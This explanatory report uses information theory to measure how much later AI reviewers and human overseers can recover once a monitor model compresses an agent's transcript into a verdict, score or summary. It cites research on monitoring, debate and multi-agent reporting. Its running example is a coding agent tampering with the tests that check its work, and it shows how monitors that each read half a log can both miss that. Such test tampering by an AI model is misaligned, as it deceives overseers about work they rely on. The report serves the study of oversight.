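# How much later AI reviewers and overseers can recover of what an early review lost

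## The case, the first review and the later reviewers

Many AI systems now work under layered review. One model reads a case in full and passes on something short, such as a verdict, a score or a summary. Other models or people then judge the case mostly from that. Developers do this because there is too much material for people, or the most expensive models, to read in full. How much the later reviewers can learn about a case beyond what the first model gave them is partly a question for information theory.

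For example, an AI coding agent at a software company might work through the night and leave a log of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with every file it opened and every command it ran. A small model reads the whole log and returns one word, "suspicious". A stronger model receives that word and a one-line description of the agent's task, and decides that a person should look at the case. In the morning, a security engineer looks at both judgments and has to rule on whether the agent tampered with the tests that check its work. The engineer and the stronger model may both be far better judges than the small model, but neither has read the log.

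Real pipelines have more parts but much the same outline. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) describes how monitor models at frontier AI companies review transcripts of what internal agents did and flag suspicious activity for human reviewers to judge. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to construct a generic pipeline, with filters and a summarising stage between the monitor and the human reviewers, who examine only a minority of cases in depth. In a medical version, described in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), AI agents at a lower tier assess a case, and the risk they assign, their confidence and their written rationale help determine whether a higher tier looks at it.

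The compression can be severe. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic uses to look for misuse of its Claude models' ability to operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. A second pass combines many of these summaries, usually from a single user, into one report, and human reviewers start from that report. The more traditional method compresses further, using a classifier to reduce each interaction to a single number.

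The volume of transcripts makes some form of staged review hard to avoid. When Anthropic searched in 2026 for cases in which its models had reached the internet during testing, it first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, about 2 per cent. The later stages of such pipelines are not well measured. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summarisation and human-review stages of its own monitoring.

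### Truth, record, output and judgment

A few letters make the problem easier to handle. Y is the truth about the case, here whether the agent tampered with the tests. X is the case record, everything the first reviewer could read, which in the example is the log. T is the first output, the word "suspicious". A later reviewer is any model or person who judges the case after T exists, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is that reviewer's judgment. In the simplest arrangement these form a chain:

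Y → X → T → Ŷ

The agent's actions shaped the log, the small model reduced the log to a word, and the engineer made a ruling from that word. Information can be lost at each step. The log may not settle the truth, for instance if the agent acted through a channel nobody recorded, and no reader of the log can make up for that. The small model may drop things that the log did contain. The engineer may misread what is left. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same chain inside a single language model, with an input X, an encoding T computed from it and a final guess, and also counts a separate loss at each step.

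The gap between X and T exists even when every participant is honest. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so what a lower-level agent has seen becomes private information that its supervisor lacks. They do not consider this a problem in itself, as long as the agents report truthfully and share the supervisor's goals. That seems too generous for a one-word verdict, because even a sincere "benign" from a well-meaning monitor leaves out whatever the monitor overlooked or noticed but judged unimportant.

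The last letter, K, stands for side knowledge, which is what a later reviewer knows about the case, or about similar cases, from sources other than the first output. K includes the one-line task description that reached the stronger model and the engineer's experience that this monitor outputs "suspicious" whenever an agent touches the payments code. K is outside the chain and is an input to Ŷ.

### Measuring what a verdict carries

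Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise when it happens, and the entropy of Y, written H(Y), is the average surprise over all the outcomes Y can have. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability one half, each worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so its entropy is 1 bit. For any yes/no event with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

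If tampering happens in one case out of a hundred, the uncertainty to remove, h(0.01), is only 0.081 bits, because anyone who always guesses "no tampering" will be right 99% of the time. The rare case may still matter a great deal, since bits measure uncertainty and not stakes.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another:

I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T),

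where H(Y|T) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once T is known. Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains it with playing cards. Somebody draws a card and asks for its suit. Four equally likely suits make 2 bits of uncertainty. On hearing that the card is red, the guesser has two suits left, which is 1 bit, so the colour carried 1 bit about the suit. The card's face value would have carried nothing, since every value is equally common in every suit.

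Now let Y be a fair coin flip and let the record X be a clear photograph of the coin. Whoever looks at the photograph knows the answer, so I(Y;X) = 1 bit. The first reviewer looks at it and reports "heads" or "tails", but gets it right only 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. (Engineers know this set-up as a binary symmetric channel, their standard model of a noisy line.) A later reader who hears "heads" should be 90% sure of heads. The uncertainty that remains is

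h(0.1) = 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits,

and the sum is the same if the report is "tails". The verdict therefore carries I(Y;T) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

A verdict from a reviewer who is wrong one time in ten is worth well under 0.9 bits, because the reader can't tell which verdicts are wrong. Counting only the share of correct verdicts would value a coin toss at half a bit, since it is right half the time, but a coin toss gives the reader no information. A reviewer who is always wrong delivers the full bit, provided the reader knows to reverse the answer.

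The missing 0.469 bits are still in the photograph. This report calls them the information loss, written I(Y;X|T), which is the information the record still holds about the truth once the first output is known. A first output is sufficient for a question if its information loss for that question is zero.

### What the chain assumes

Writing Y → X → T → Ŷ assumes that the variables form a Markov chain, which can be false in practice. In a Markov chain, each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, describes the last variable in a three-step chain as drawn from the middle one without using the "history" before it. Xie, in lecture notes on the same subject, writes that past and future are independent given the present. In the engineer's case, the present is the word "suspicious".

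A thought experiment shows what the assumption implies. Suppose we take a large number of logs that the first review called "suspicious" and sort them into two groups, one where the agent tampered with the tests and one where it did nothing wrong. For each log, we send the engineer only that word. If the word is the engineer's only source of information about the log, the engineer will condemn the same share of both groups, apart from chance. Skill makes no difference, because the engineer receives the same word every time. If the engineer condemns a noticeably larger share of the logs with tampering, some other information reached them. A colleague may have mentioned that the tests had started passing too easily, or the engineer may have opened the log.

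Where the chain does hold, the data processing inequality applies, so processing T without any other source cannot increase the information it carries about Y. The condition about other sources is easy to leave out when restating the result. Chodrow includes it, writing that processing leaves one with less information "in the absence of additional information sources".

### Critics, debates and recursive schemes

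Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen the later layers of review, mostly in work on scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

A critic is a model that writes out the faults it finds in another model's work. Overseers want critics because people often miss flaws they would recognise if someone pointed them out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained critics for summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022), and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained critics for computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

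In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable or less informed judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped that each side's incentive to expose the other's errors would narrow a huge case to a single line of argument that the judge could follow.

A recursive scheme splits a judgment into smaller judgments, or has models help review other models, until a trusted judge can decide one piece. This is attractive because a person who could never assess the whole task may still be able to assess its parts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei combine solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for a harder problem. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), each trained agent helps the user evaluate the next.

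These names don't indicate who has read what. A critic that receives the 200,000-token log has far more to work with than one that receives only the word "suspicious", but a pipeline diagram might show the same box for both.

### Three questions to ask of any later layer

Comparing I(Y;T) with I(Y;X) shows how much of the relevant information is in the first output, regardless of who reads it later. The output's length is a poor guide to this. Tulsiani gives the example of a coin that has one of two known biases and a record of many tosses. The number of heads is enough to work out which bias the coin has, so the order of the tosses can be discarded without loss. But the number of heads may be nearly useless to an investigator who suspects that somebody swapped the coin halfway through, because that question requires the order. The engineer's one-word verdict has the same weakness. It may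 work tolerably for the question "should someone look at this?" and very badly for "which test did the agent alter?"

Mutual information doesn't account for the effort a later reader needs to extract the information. Suppose the small model had passed on, without comment, a list of forty edits to the test files. The list might imply the truth, but a reader would have to work out what the edits do in combination to see it. A hurried engineer would get little from this, while a strong model with an hour to spend might get everything from the same list. Usable information is the part that a reader with limited computing power can extract and use. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes deeper search or a better representation, which improve access to consequences already implicit in fixed data, from observation, intervention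 and independent verification, which add new information.

What a later reader can recover depends partly on whether they can reach another source, such as the record itself, side knowledge, or a participant who has read the record. Sumers and colleagues report that at Anthropic, a reviewer who agreed that a usage report pointed to a violation then read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This gave the reviewer access to the record itself, so the report no longer limited what they could find out. But it happened only when the report seemed to show a violation, so a user whose report looked harmless did not get the same second reading.

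Debate also depends on whether the debaters can see the original evidence. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of material that is too large for the judge to read, provided they cannot lie about those parts. They note that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden. The judge can recover the whole bit if the debaters can show the photograph. Debaters who have heard only the 90% verdict cannot add to the 0.531 bits the judge already had.

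## What a reviewer who sees only the first output can know

A later reader of the coin verdict sees either "heads" or "tails", and each is right nine times in ten. Repeating the verdict is therefore right 90% of the time, and reversing it is right 10% of the time. Any other policy mixes the two, so its accuracy falls between 10% and 90% (reversing one verdict in five, for instance, gives 74%). So no reader of the verdict alone can beat 90% on average, and neither can a panel of a hundred readers who all see only that same word.

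The data processing inequality extends this kind of limit from coins to any truth, any record and any first output.

### The inequality and its proof

For the chain Y → X → T → Ŷ, the inequality is

I(Y;Ŷ) ≤ I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X).

The first output carries no more information about the truth than the record does, and the later reviewer's judgment carries no more than the first output. Nielsen (1998) summarises this in *Quantum Information Theory* by saying that information a chain has lost is gone forever.

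The proof is short, and Chodrow gives a version of it. It uses the information loss, I(Y;X|T), and the matching term I(Y;T|X), which is what the verdict adds for someone who already knows the record. It also needs the chain rule, by which the information from two sources together equals what one of them gives plus what the other then adds. The total is the same whichever source comes first, so there are two ways to write it:

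I(Y;X,T) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;T|X)

I(Y;X,T) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T)

In the upper line, somebody studies the record and then hears the verdict. Since the first reviewer made the verdict from the record and nothing else, hearing it adds nothing, and I(Y;T|X) = 0. (This is still true if the first reviewer is partly random, as language models usually are, provided the randomness has nothing to do with the truth.) Setting the two lines equal leaves

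I(Y;X) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T).

The last term can't be negative, because learning something never raises uncertainty on average. So I(Y;T) is at most I(Y;X). The same steps with T in place of X and Ŷ in place of T give the other half of the inequality.

Rearranging the equation gives the information loss as a difference:

I(Y;X|T) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;T).

For the coin this is 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits, as before. The subtraction is valid only if the first reviewer had no source besides the record. A reviewer who also saw the coin land could report more than a blurred photograph shows, and the difference would then be negative.

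Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to messages between AI agents and add an argument that needs no information theory. Whatever rule a reader uses to answer a question from a message, someone with the full context could write the same message, apply the same rule, and make exactly as many errors. The best use of the full context is at least as good as this, so the lowest error rate achievable with the message is never below the lowest achievable with the context.

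### Outputs that lose nothing

Somebody who knows a sufficient output and then opens the record will, if they reason correctly, leave their probability for Y where it was.

A sufficient output can still leave the truth uncertain. If the photograph is blurred and supports only a 70% probability of heads, a reviewer who reports "70% heads" has lost nothing, but the reader remains quite uncertain. Recovering the truth with certainty requires the stronger condition I(Y;T) = H(Y), which no reviewer can meet if the record is too poor.

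A sufficient output can be very short. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used the fact that the probabilities an observation implies for the competing hypotheses are a sufficient report of that observation. For a yes/no question, that report can be a single number. If the small model could work out and report exactly how probable the 200,000-token log makes tampering, the engineer would learn nothing more about whether tampering occurred by reading the log.

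No real monitor computes that number exactly, and calibration, the usual check on stated probabilities, is a much weaker standard. A reviewer is calibrated if, for example, the answer is yes in 80% of the cases it gives 80%. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) describes two calibrated forecasters. One only ever says 0 or 1 and is always right, and the other repeats the prior probability every time. If agents tamper with 1% of logs, a monitor that outputs "1%" for every log is perfectly calibrated, but its output carries zero bits of information about which logs they tampered with.

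### What a stated confidence adds

Suppose the reviewer of the coin photographs now attaches a calibrated confidence to each verdict, 99% on half the cases and 81% on the rest. The reviewer is no better at reading photographs than before, since the average of 99% and 81% is 90%. The uncertainty left after a 99% verdict is h(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits, and after an 81% verdict it is h(0.19) ≈ 0.701 bits. The average is 0.391 bits, so the output now carries

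1 − 0.391 = 0.609 bits,

compared with 0.531 for the bare verdict.

The extra 0.078 bits don't help a reader whose only option is to call every coin. Even a verdict that is 81% likely to be right is worth following, so the reader follows every verdict and is still right 90% of the time.

They are very useful to a reader who can reread some of the photographs. If the reader rereads the doubtful half perfectly, overall accuracy rises to (99% + 100%)/2 = 99.5%, or 5 errors per thousand cases. With bare verdicts, the reader would have to choose half the photographs at random, and accuracy would reach only 95%, or 50 errors per thousand. If the rereader is right only 95% of the time, rereading the doubtful half brings overall accuracy to 97% instead of 99.5%.

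The improvement to 99.5% doesn't contradict the inequality, because the information that corrects the doubtful verdicts comes from the photographs. The reader uses the confidence only to choose which photographs to open.

Confidence can also help a reader who never sees a photograph, if the reader can decline to act. Suppose acting on a correct verdict gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 10, and doing nothing scores 0. With bare verdicts, acting yields an average of 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 points, so the reader does best by never acting and scores 0. A reader who also sees confidences can act on the 99% verdicts, gaining an average of 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 points each time, and do nothing on the rest, which averages 0.445 points across all cases.

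### Reports that are worse for every decision

Blackwell's work compares reports by the decisions they allow, which applies to cases like these more directly than a count of bits does. One report is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, perhaps by adding random noise. The bare verdict is a garbling of the verdict with confidence, since anyone can delete the confidence. Expressed as a probability, the fuller report is 0.99, 0.81, 0.19 or 0.01, and the garbling replaces the upper two values with 0.90 and the lower two with 0.10. DeGroot calls the expert who gives the fuller report "more refined".

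A garbled report is never better than the original for any decision problem, because whoever holds the original can garble it themselves and then decide exactly as they would have with the garbled version (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*). This is true whatever actions are available and however bad each mistake would be, provided the reader makes the best use of the report.

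The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if one report is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for a choice between two hypotheses and left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proves it without restricting the number of outcomes an experiment can have.

Rounding a monitor's score to "low", "medium" or "high" before passing it on therefore can't help an ideal reader. The designer of a review pipeline may still have reasons to do it, but only because real readers have limitations, such as getting distracted.

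*Weighted Garbling* (2024) describes Blackwell's order as quite demanding and notes that many pairs of experiments are not comparable under it. Two monitors that detect different kinds of misbehaviour usually can't be ranked this way. But clear rankings do occur in practice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares several image-classifying models across a family of simple payoff functions that together cover all decision problems. VisionTransformer ranked first and Inception v3 last on every function. An overseer who could have only one of these models' outputs should therefore choose VisionTransformer's for any decision.

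### Sufficient for which question?

An output can keep all the information needed to answer one question but lose some or even all of what is needed to answer another, as with the count of heads in a record of coin tosses.

For example, the record might be a photograph of two fair coins, tossed independently. The first reviewer always correctly reports how the left coin landed, so the loss is zero for that question. A later overseer asks whether the two coins match. The record holds 1 bit of information about this, which is enough to answer completely. The report holds none, because however the left coin landed, the right coin matches it half the time.

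Similarly, even an exact probability of tampering might be no help to an overseer who asks a month later whether the agent also copied customer data.

*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tests a version of this on language models. Compaction means shortening a text so that a model can keep working with it. In the method tested, a model estimates how likely each sentence is to be needed to answer a known question, and keeps the sentences with the highest estimates. The same model then answers questions from the shortened text, including some that were hidden when the sentences were chosen. On MultiRC, a reading dataset where several questions share one text, the selection helped with hidden questions only where they relied on the same evidence as the known one. So it helped later overseers who happened to need the same sentences.

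No short output can answer every later question as well as the full record. A later reviewer may ask exactly what the record contains, and only an output from which the reader could rebuild the record loses nothing on that question. Buscemi (2016), in *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws*, proves a related result about comparing two reports on the same material. If an ideal reader of the first report can guess at least as well as an ideal reader of the second on every question, the second report is a garbling of the first. This fails if mutual information replaces the chance of guessing correctly, because the first report can carry at least as many bits as the second on every question without the second being a garbling of it.

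### When the limit applies

The proof requires that the later reviewer has no other access to the record and no side knowledge about the case. Its use of mutual information also assumes that the reviewer has unlimited computing power.

A pipeline may give the reviewer more than the first output without anyone noticing. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) isolates the effect of this extra access by having the same AI judge look for defects in an output twice, once with the output alone and once with the source material it was supposed to follow as well. The model, prompt, settings and scoring rules stay the same, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the source material. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) makes a similar comparison by giving a stage the original problem again. It reports losses of up to 40 accuracy points in pipelines whose later stages receive only the previous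 stage's output.

Hidden access can also show up in the results, as in the thought experiment with the sorted logs. Buscemi describes the inequality as a law for systems that run without an external memory, and proves that a system with an external memory must violate some inequality of this kind. If a reader who supposedly gets only bare coin verdicts is right 96% of the time over thousands of coins, either the reader has another source or someone mismeasured the verdicts.

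Side knowledge K raises the ceiling from I(Y;T) to

I(Y;T,K) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;K|T),

and the added term can be much larger than K's value on its own. DeGroot gives an example with two calibrated experts, each of whom always states a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. Either prediction alone carries only about 0.14 bits. But the numbers are such that the event happens exactly when the two experts agree, so someone who hears both knows the answer for certain. Less extreme versions are common. In the comparison of image models, human judgments contained useful information that each model's output lacked, and each model added information to the human judgments. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that the value of an AI signal to a person should normally be assessed jointly with what the person already knows.

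K includes only some of what an experienced reviewer knows. The formula for I(Y;T) already assumes a reader who knows exactly how often the first reviewer errs, and in which direction. When the engineer learns that a third of the monitor's flags are false alarms, the engineer gets closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise it. Learning that this agent was working on the payments code, where the monitor flags everything, can raise the ceiling because it is information about the case.

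I(Y;T) is still a valid upper bound for readers with less computing power, though they fall short of it. But they can't rely on X being more useful to them than T. A person with ten minutes may judge better from a good summary than from a 200,000-token log, even though the log contains more. Tran and Kiela concede the same for language models, which often use long contexts badly. Once a model is effectively working from a degraded version of its context, the theorem no longer guarantees that it beats a well-designed chain of messages.

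Their experiments, on questions that require combining several facts, had mixed results. With 500 tokens of reasoning, a single model averaged 39.0% correct and a sequence of agents passing messages averaged 37.6%. With only 100 tokens, which the authors consider too few for useful reasoning by either arrangement, the single model averaged 29.0% and the sequence 36.4%. Usable information, unlike mutual information, can increase with processing.

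### Averages and costs

Every quantity in the inequality is an average over cases, so a single verdict can leave a reader less certain than before. Suppose that 1% of logs involve tampering, and that a monitor flags 90% of those and 2% of the innocent ones. Before the verdict, the uncertainty is 0.081 bits. After a flag, the probability of tampering is about 31% and the uncertainty rises to 0.90 bits. The monitor still reduces the average uncertainty by more than half, mostly by making the unflagged logs a little safer to ignore. Similarly, the 90% limit applies to what a policy can achieve over many cases, so a reader who sees only the verdicts could still get a given coin right, or the next ten.

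A report with more bits of information can be less useful than one with fewer, because bits don't measure stakes. Rauh and colleagues give an abstract example that translates easily into monitoring. Of the logs that reach an engineer, 3/8 are harmless, 3/8 involve tampering with tests, and 1/4 involve stolen credentials. The engineer has time either to restore the tests or to revoke the credentials, and earns 1 point for taking the right action on a bad log and nothing otherwise.

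Monitor A outputs "low" for two thirds of the harmless logs and two thirds of the tampering logs, and "high" for everything else. Monitor B outputs "low" for all the harmless logs and one third of the tampering logs, and "high" for everything else. Monitor B's output gives about 0.66 bits of information about the kind of log, and monitor A's gives only 0.31. But an engineer who restores the tests on "low" and revokes the credentials on "high" earns 1/2 point per log with monitor A, while no policy earns more than 3/8 with monitor B. Monitor B is very good at recognising harmless logs, but that doesn't help this engineer. It outputs "high" for most of the tampering logs, so the engineer can't tell those from the logs of stolen credentials.

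## How much summaries, verdicts and probability reports lose

The ceiling I(Y;T) is easy to calculate for a coin but practically impossible for a hospital record, because nobody can list every possible record and every summary a language model might write of it. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) estimate it for long documents in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) invent small tasks with known probabilities, so they can calculate the loss exactly and compare it with what language models do.

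### Small models that summarise for large ones

He et al. study pipelines in which a small compressor model reads a long document and writes a summary, and a predictor model answers a question from the summary alone. The compressor is the first reviewer and the summary is T. In most of the tests, the compressor knew the question and was told to include only the information needed to answer it, without giving the answer.

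The researchers used five datasets. LongHealth has the records of 20 fictional patients, with 5,000 to 7,000 words per patient. FinanceBench has questions about company filings, and QASPER has questions about scientific papers. For these three, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the final answers were correct. For the other two, WildChat (conversations with chatbots) and FineWeb (web pages), the researchers measured the probability a language model assigned to the reference answer after reading the summary.

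On LongHealth, replacing a Qwen-2.5 compressor of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised the pipeline's accuracy by a relative 60%. Enlarging the predictor from 70 billion parameters to 405 billion raised accuracy by only 12% on LongHealth and by no more than 1% on FinanceBench. He et al. conclude that developers should put computing power into the compressor first.

This fits the data processing inequality, but the two upgrades start from very different levels of ability. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reads medical records poorly, while one with 70 billion already reads short summaries well. Predictors improved a lot between 1 billion parameters and the 8–70 billion range, and levelled off only after that. A pipeline whose first reviewer is already strong might gain much less from replacing it with a stronger one.

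The models are also old. The compressors came mainly from the Llama 3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma 3 families and had at most 14 billion parameters, apart from some tests with Qwen-3. The predictors were GPT-4o, Llama 3 models and Qwen-2.5-72B. All of these models came out in 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about a pipeline built today.

With compressors of 7–8 billion parameters, the pipeline scored 4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did when reading the full LongHealth records, which is a gain in usable information.

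### The estimator and its ceiling

He and colleagues also wanted a score for summaries that doesn't depend on anyone's answers, and chose I(X;T), the information that the summary carries about the record. To estimate it, they take N documents and have the compressor summarise each one several times. For each summary t of a document x, a language model supplies the probability of writing exactly that text given x, and given each of the N documents in turn. The estimate is the average, over all the summaries, of

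log [ p(t|x) / ( (1/N) Σ p(t|xₗ) ) ],

where the sum runs over all N documents. (In practice every probability is also conditional on the question.)

If a summary fits every document equally well, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If it fits only its own document, the other terms in the sum are zero and the ratio is N, its maximum, because the summary's own document is always one of the N. The estimate therefore never exceeds log N. On the question-answering datasets N was 20, which caps the estimate at log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, however detailed the summaries are.

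The estimator therefore measures how well a summary identifies which of 20 documents it came from. The largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma 3 compressors reached the 4.3-bit cap on LongHealth, and on FinanceBench compressors reached it at 3 billion parameters. Once compressors reach the cap, the score can't distinguish an adequate summary from an excellent one. Worse, a summary could reach the cap by giving the patient's name and date of birth and nothing relevant to the question. A one-word verdict carries at most 1 bit about the record, but that bit may be the one the overseer needs. For oversight, the important quantity is I(Y;T), which can be low even when I(X;T) is high.

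The estimate tracked performance on FineWeb, where summaries with higher estimates made the reference answers more predictable (a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model). But larger models write summaries that are better in most respects, so this correlation doesn't show that the estimate would detect one crucial omission in an otherwise good summary. The absolute values are also not very reliable. Very small models gave high probabilities to nonsense, so the researchers mostly calculated the probabilities with a model of 7–8 billion parameters from another family. Changing this model moved all the estimates up or down together but didn't change how the compressors compared.

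### What the summaries got wrong

He and colleagues sorted the compressors' errors into three kinds. The summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of them, contained no answer in 33.3%, and left out some of the necessary detail in 30.4%.

One question was when a patient, Mr Fisher, was first diagnosed with heart disease. His record mentions a heart attack in 1989, but the summary dated the diagnosis to October 1995, during a kidney biopsy. Another question was about a heart procedure he had in May 1995, but the summary described a urological operation in 2020 instead. A third was where a different patient's cancer had spread. The record lists the brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bones. The summary mentioned a brain tumour and the lymph nodes in the neck, but reduced the rest to "multiple metastases".

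A later reviewer can see that the summary about the urological operation doesn't answer the question, and can ask again. "Multiple metastases" at least indicates that there is more to find. The date of 1995 looks like any other date. A doctor might distrust that summary because a kidney biopsy is an odd way to discover heart disease, but couldn't work out the date of 1989 from medical knowledge.

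Asking again helps somewhat. When a Llama predictor could send follow-up requests to a small compressor that still had the record, the second round increased the estimated information, but the third added nothing.

### Two honest reports that carry nothing

Chu and Shen study cases where several AI agents each hold part of the evidence. Write U for all the private evidence together, S for what everyone can see, and P for the list of probabilities that the agents report. They score a forecast by its log loss, which is log(1/p) if the forecaster gave probability p to what actually happened. The lowest average log loss that anyone can achieve equals the uncertainty that remains. Their reporting loss is the difference between the best achievable from the reports and the best achievable from the evidence itself:

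Δ = H(Y|S,P) − H(Y|S,U) = I(Y;U|S,P).

This is the same information loss, with the probability reports as the first output. The definition assumes that every agent states exactly the right probability given its own evidence, so any loss comes from the form of the report.

In the main example, a customer ordered one of two connector types and a warehouse delivered one of the two. Each type is equally likely to be ordered and equally likely to be delivered, and the delivery is independent of the order. The first agent sees the order and the second sees the delivery. Y is whether the delivery matches the order.

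Whether the first agent sees that the customer ordered type A or type B, the delivery is equally likely to be either type, so the correct probability of a match is 50%. The same is true for the second agent. Both therefore always report 50%, and someone who receives both reports learns nothing about whether the types match. Someone who saw both connector types would know. The reporting loss is therefore the whole 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, the unit Chu and Shen use (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

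An exact probability is a sufficient output when a single reviewer has read the whole record, but it may not be when reviewers split the record, as they naturally might with a long log. Suppose one monitor reads the first half of the coding agent's log, where the user forbids changes to a certain test file, and another reads the second half, where the agent edits that file. Each half might look innocent on its own, and both monitors could correctly report a low probability of tampering.

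Probability reports are enough if the agents' pieces of evidence are independent given the truth and the shared information. Chu and Shen's monitoring task meets this condition. Three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty, and all of them see a shared inspection. Suppose the inspection puts the odds of a fault at 3 to 1 and every sensor indicates a fault. Each sensor multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each agent reports 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice corrects this and gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4%. Pooling the reports of two Qwen3.5 models (with 9 and 27 billion parameters) this way gave the right probability for all 32 patterns of evidence.

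The researchers then made the connector task harder by adding capacity and temperature requirements. This gave 64 combinations of order and product, and they used 60 for the test. Pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of the 60. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves to a model, the model got all 60 right. The two Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so bad estimates don't explain the difference.

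Even a score of 44 out of 60 overstates how useful the probability reports are. The product doesn't fit in 46 of the 64 combinations, so a judge who always answered "incompatible" would be right 72% of the time, about as often as the pooled reports. Counting through the combinations shows that no reader of the two probabilities could do better than 72%. The specifications contain 0.86 bits of information about whether the product fits, and the two exact probabilities together contain about 0.22.

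Chu and Shen tested the formula over a range of losses by giving each of two agents a noisy sensor and one digit of a two-digit binary code. Whether the digits matched was a further clue, which neither agent could use alone. Across nine settings, the calculated loss ranged from 0 to 0.693 nats. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the observed penalty for pooling the agents' probabilities, rather than having one model read all the facts, was within 0.020 nats of the calculated loss in every setting.

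The calculated loss and the observed penalty are guaranteed to match if the agents state exact probabilities and the reader of the facts makes no mistakes, so the result is mainly evidence that the 27-billion-parameter model came close to this ideal on a simple task. The 9-billion-parameter model did not come close. In one setting, the calculated loss was 0.074 nats but the observed penalty was 0.375 nats, even after excluding invalid answers, because the model misjudged its own probabilities and also read the full facts badly.

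### Choosing what to send

A well-formatted message can still leave out what the reader needs. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent holds a manual with a yes/no decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and another knows which code has come up. Their messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the manual holder had to send entries without knowing the code, a fixed rule sent the first seven, and the final reader was right in 74 of 100 cases. Those seven included the needed entry in only 29 cases, so many of the correct answers were guesses. When the other agent sent the code first, the reader was right in all 100. When the manual holder knew the code from the start, the reader was right in all 100 cases with either method.

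Communication theory explains the advantage of asking the question first. Someone who holds 64 independent yes/no entries and doesn't know which one will be asked about has to send roughly 64 bits to cover them all. If the questioner first names the entry, which takes 6 bits, the holder can reply with 1 bit.

Language models that chose the entries themselves did worse than the fixed rule. The two Qwen models sent an average of 2.8 and 4.9 entries, although seven would fit, and the needed entry reached the reader in 10 and 19 cases out of 100. The researchers' cautious guidance, which suggested sending at most five, was partly responsible.

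Asking first no longer helped when the manual was written in hexadecimal digits. The 64 entries and the code then took about 30 tokens, so the whole manual fitted and the reader was right every time. A 200,000-token log can't be shortened this way without losing information, so an overseer of AI agents will usually gain from asking first. In the reading test from *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, with texts cut to a quarter of their length, choosing sentences for a known question raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points over deleting sentences at random.

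Asking first works only if the question gets through. Gemma 4, a smaller model, failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and scored 35 out of 50, slightly below the 37 it scored without asking. It was right in all 16 exchanges where the reader received both the code and the needed entry.

### Complete messages that the reader misuses

Chu and Shen also sent a manual of 1,024 entries in hexadecimal. The 27-billion-parameter model that read it received the whole manual and the code, but found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. Since I(Y;T) was at its maximum, all three errors came from the reader. When the same prompts were rerun with eight times the reasoning allowance, the model got all 25 right. Asking first also scored 25 and delivered far fewer tokens to the agents, but it used about eight times as much computation as the original reading.

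The reader's confidence did not reliably show whether it had the information it needed. When the agents took turns speaking, the 9-billion-parameter model made 18 errors on lookup questions. In all 18, the code had not reached the reader, yet the reader gave a probability of 0 or 1 in 17 of them.

### Results with stronger models

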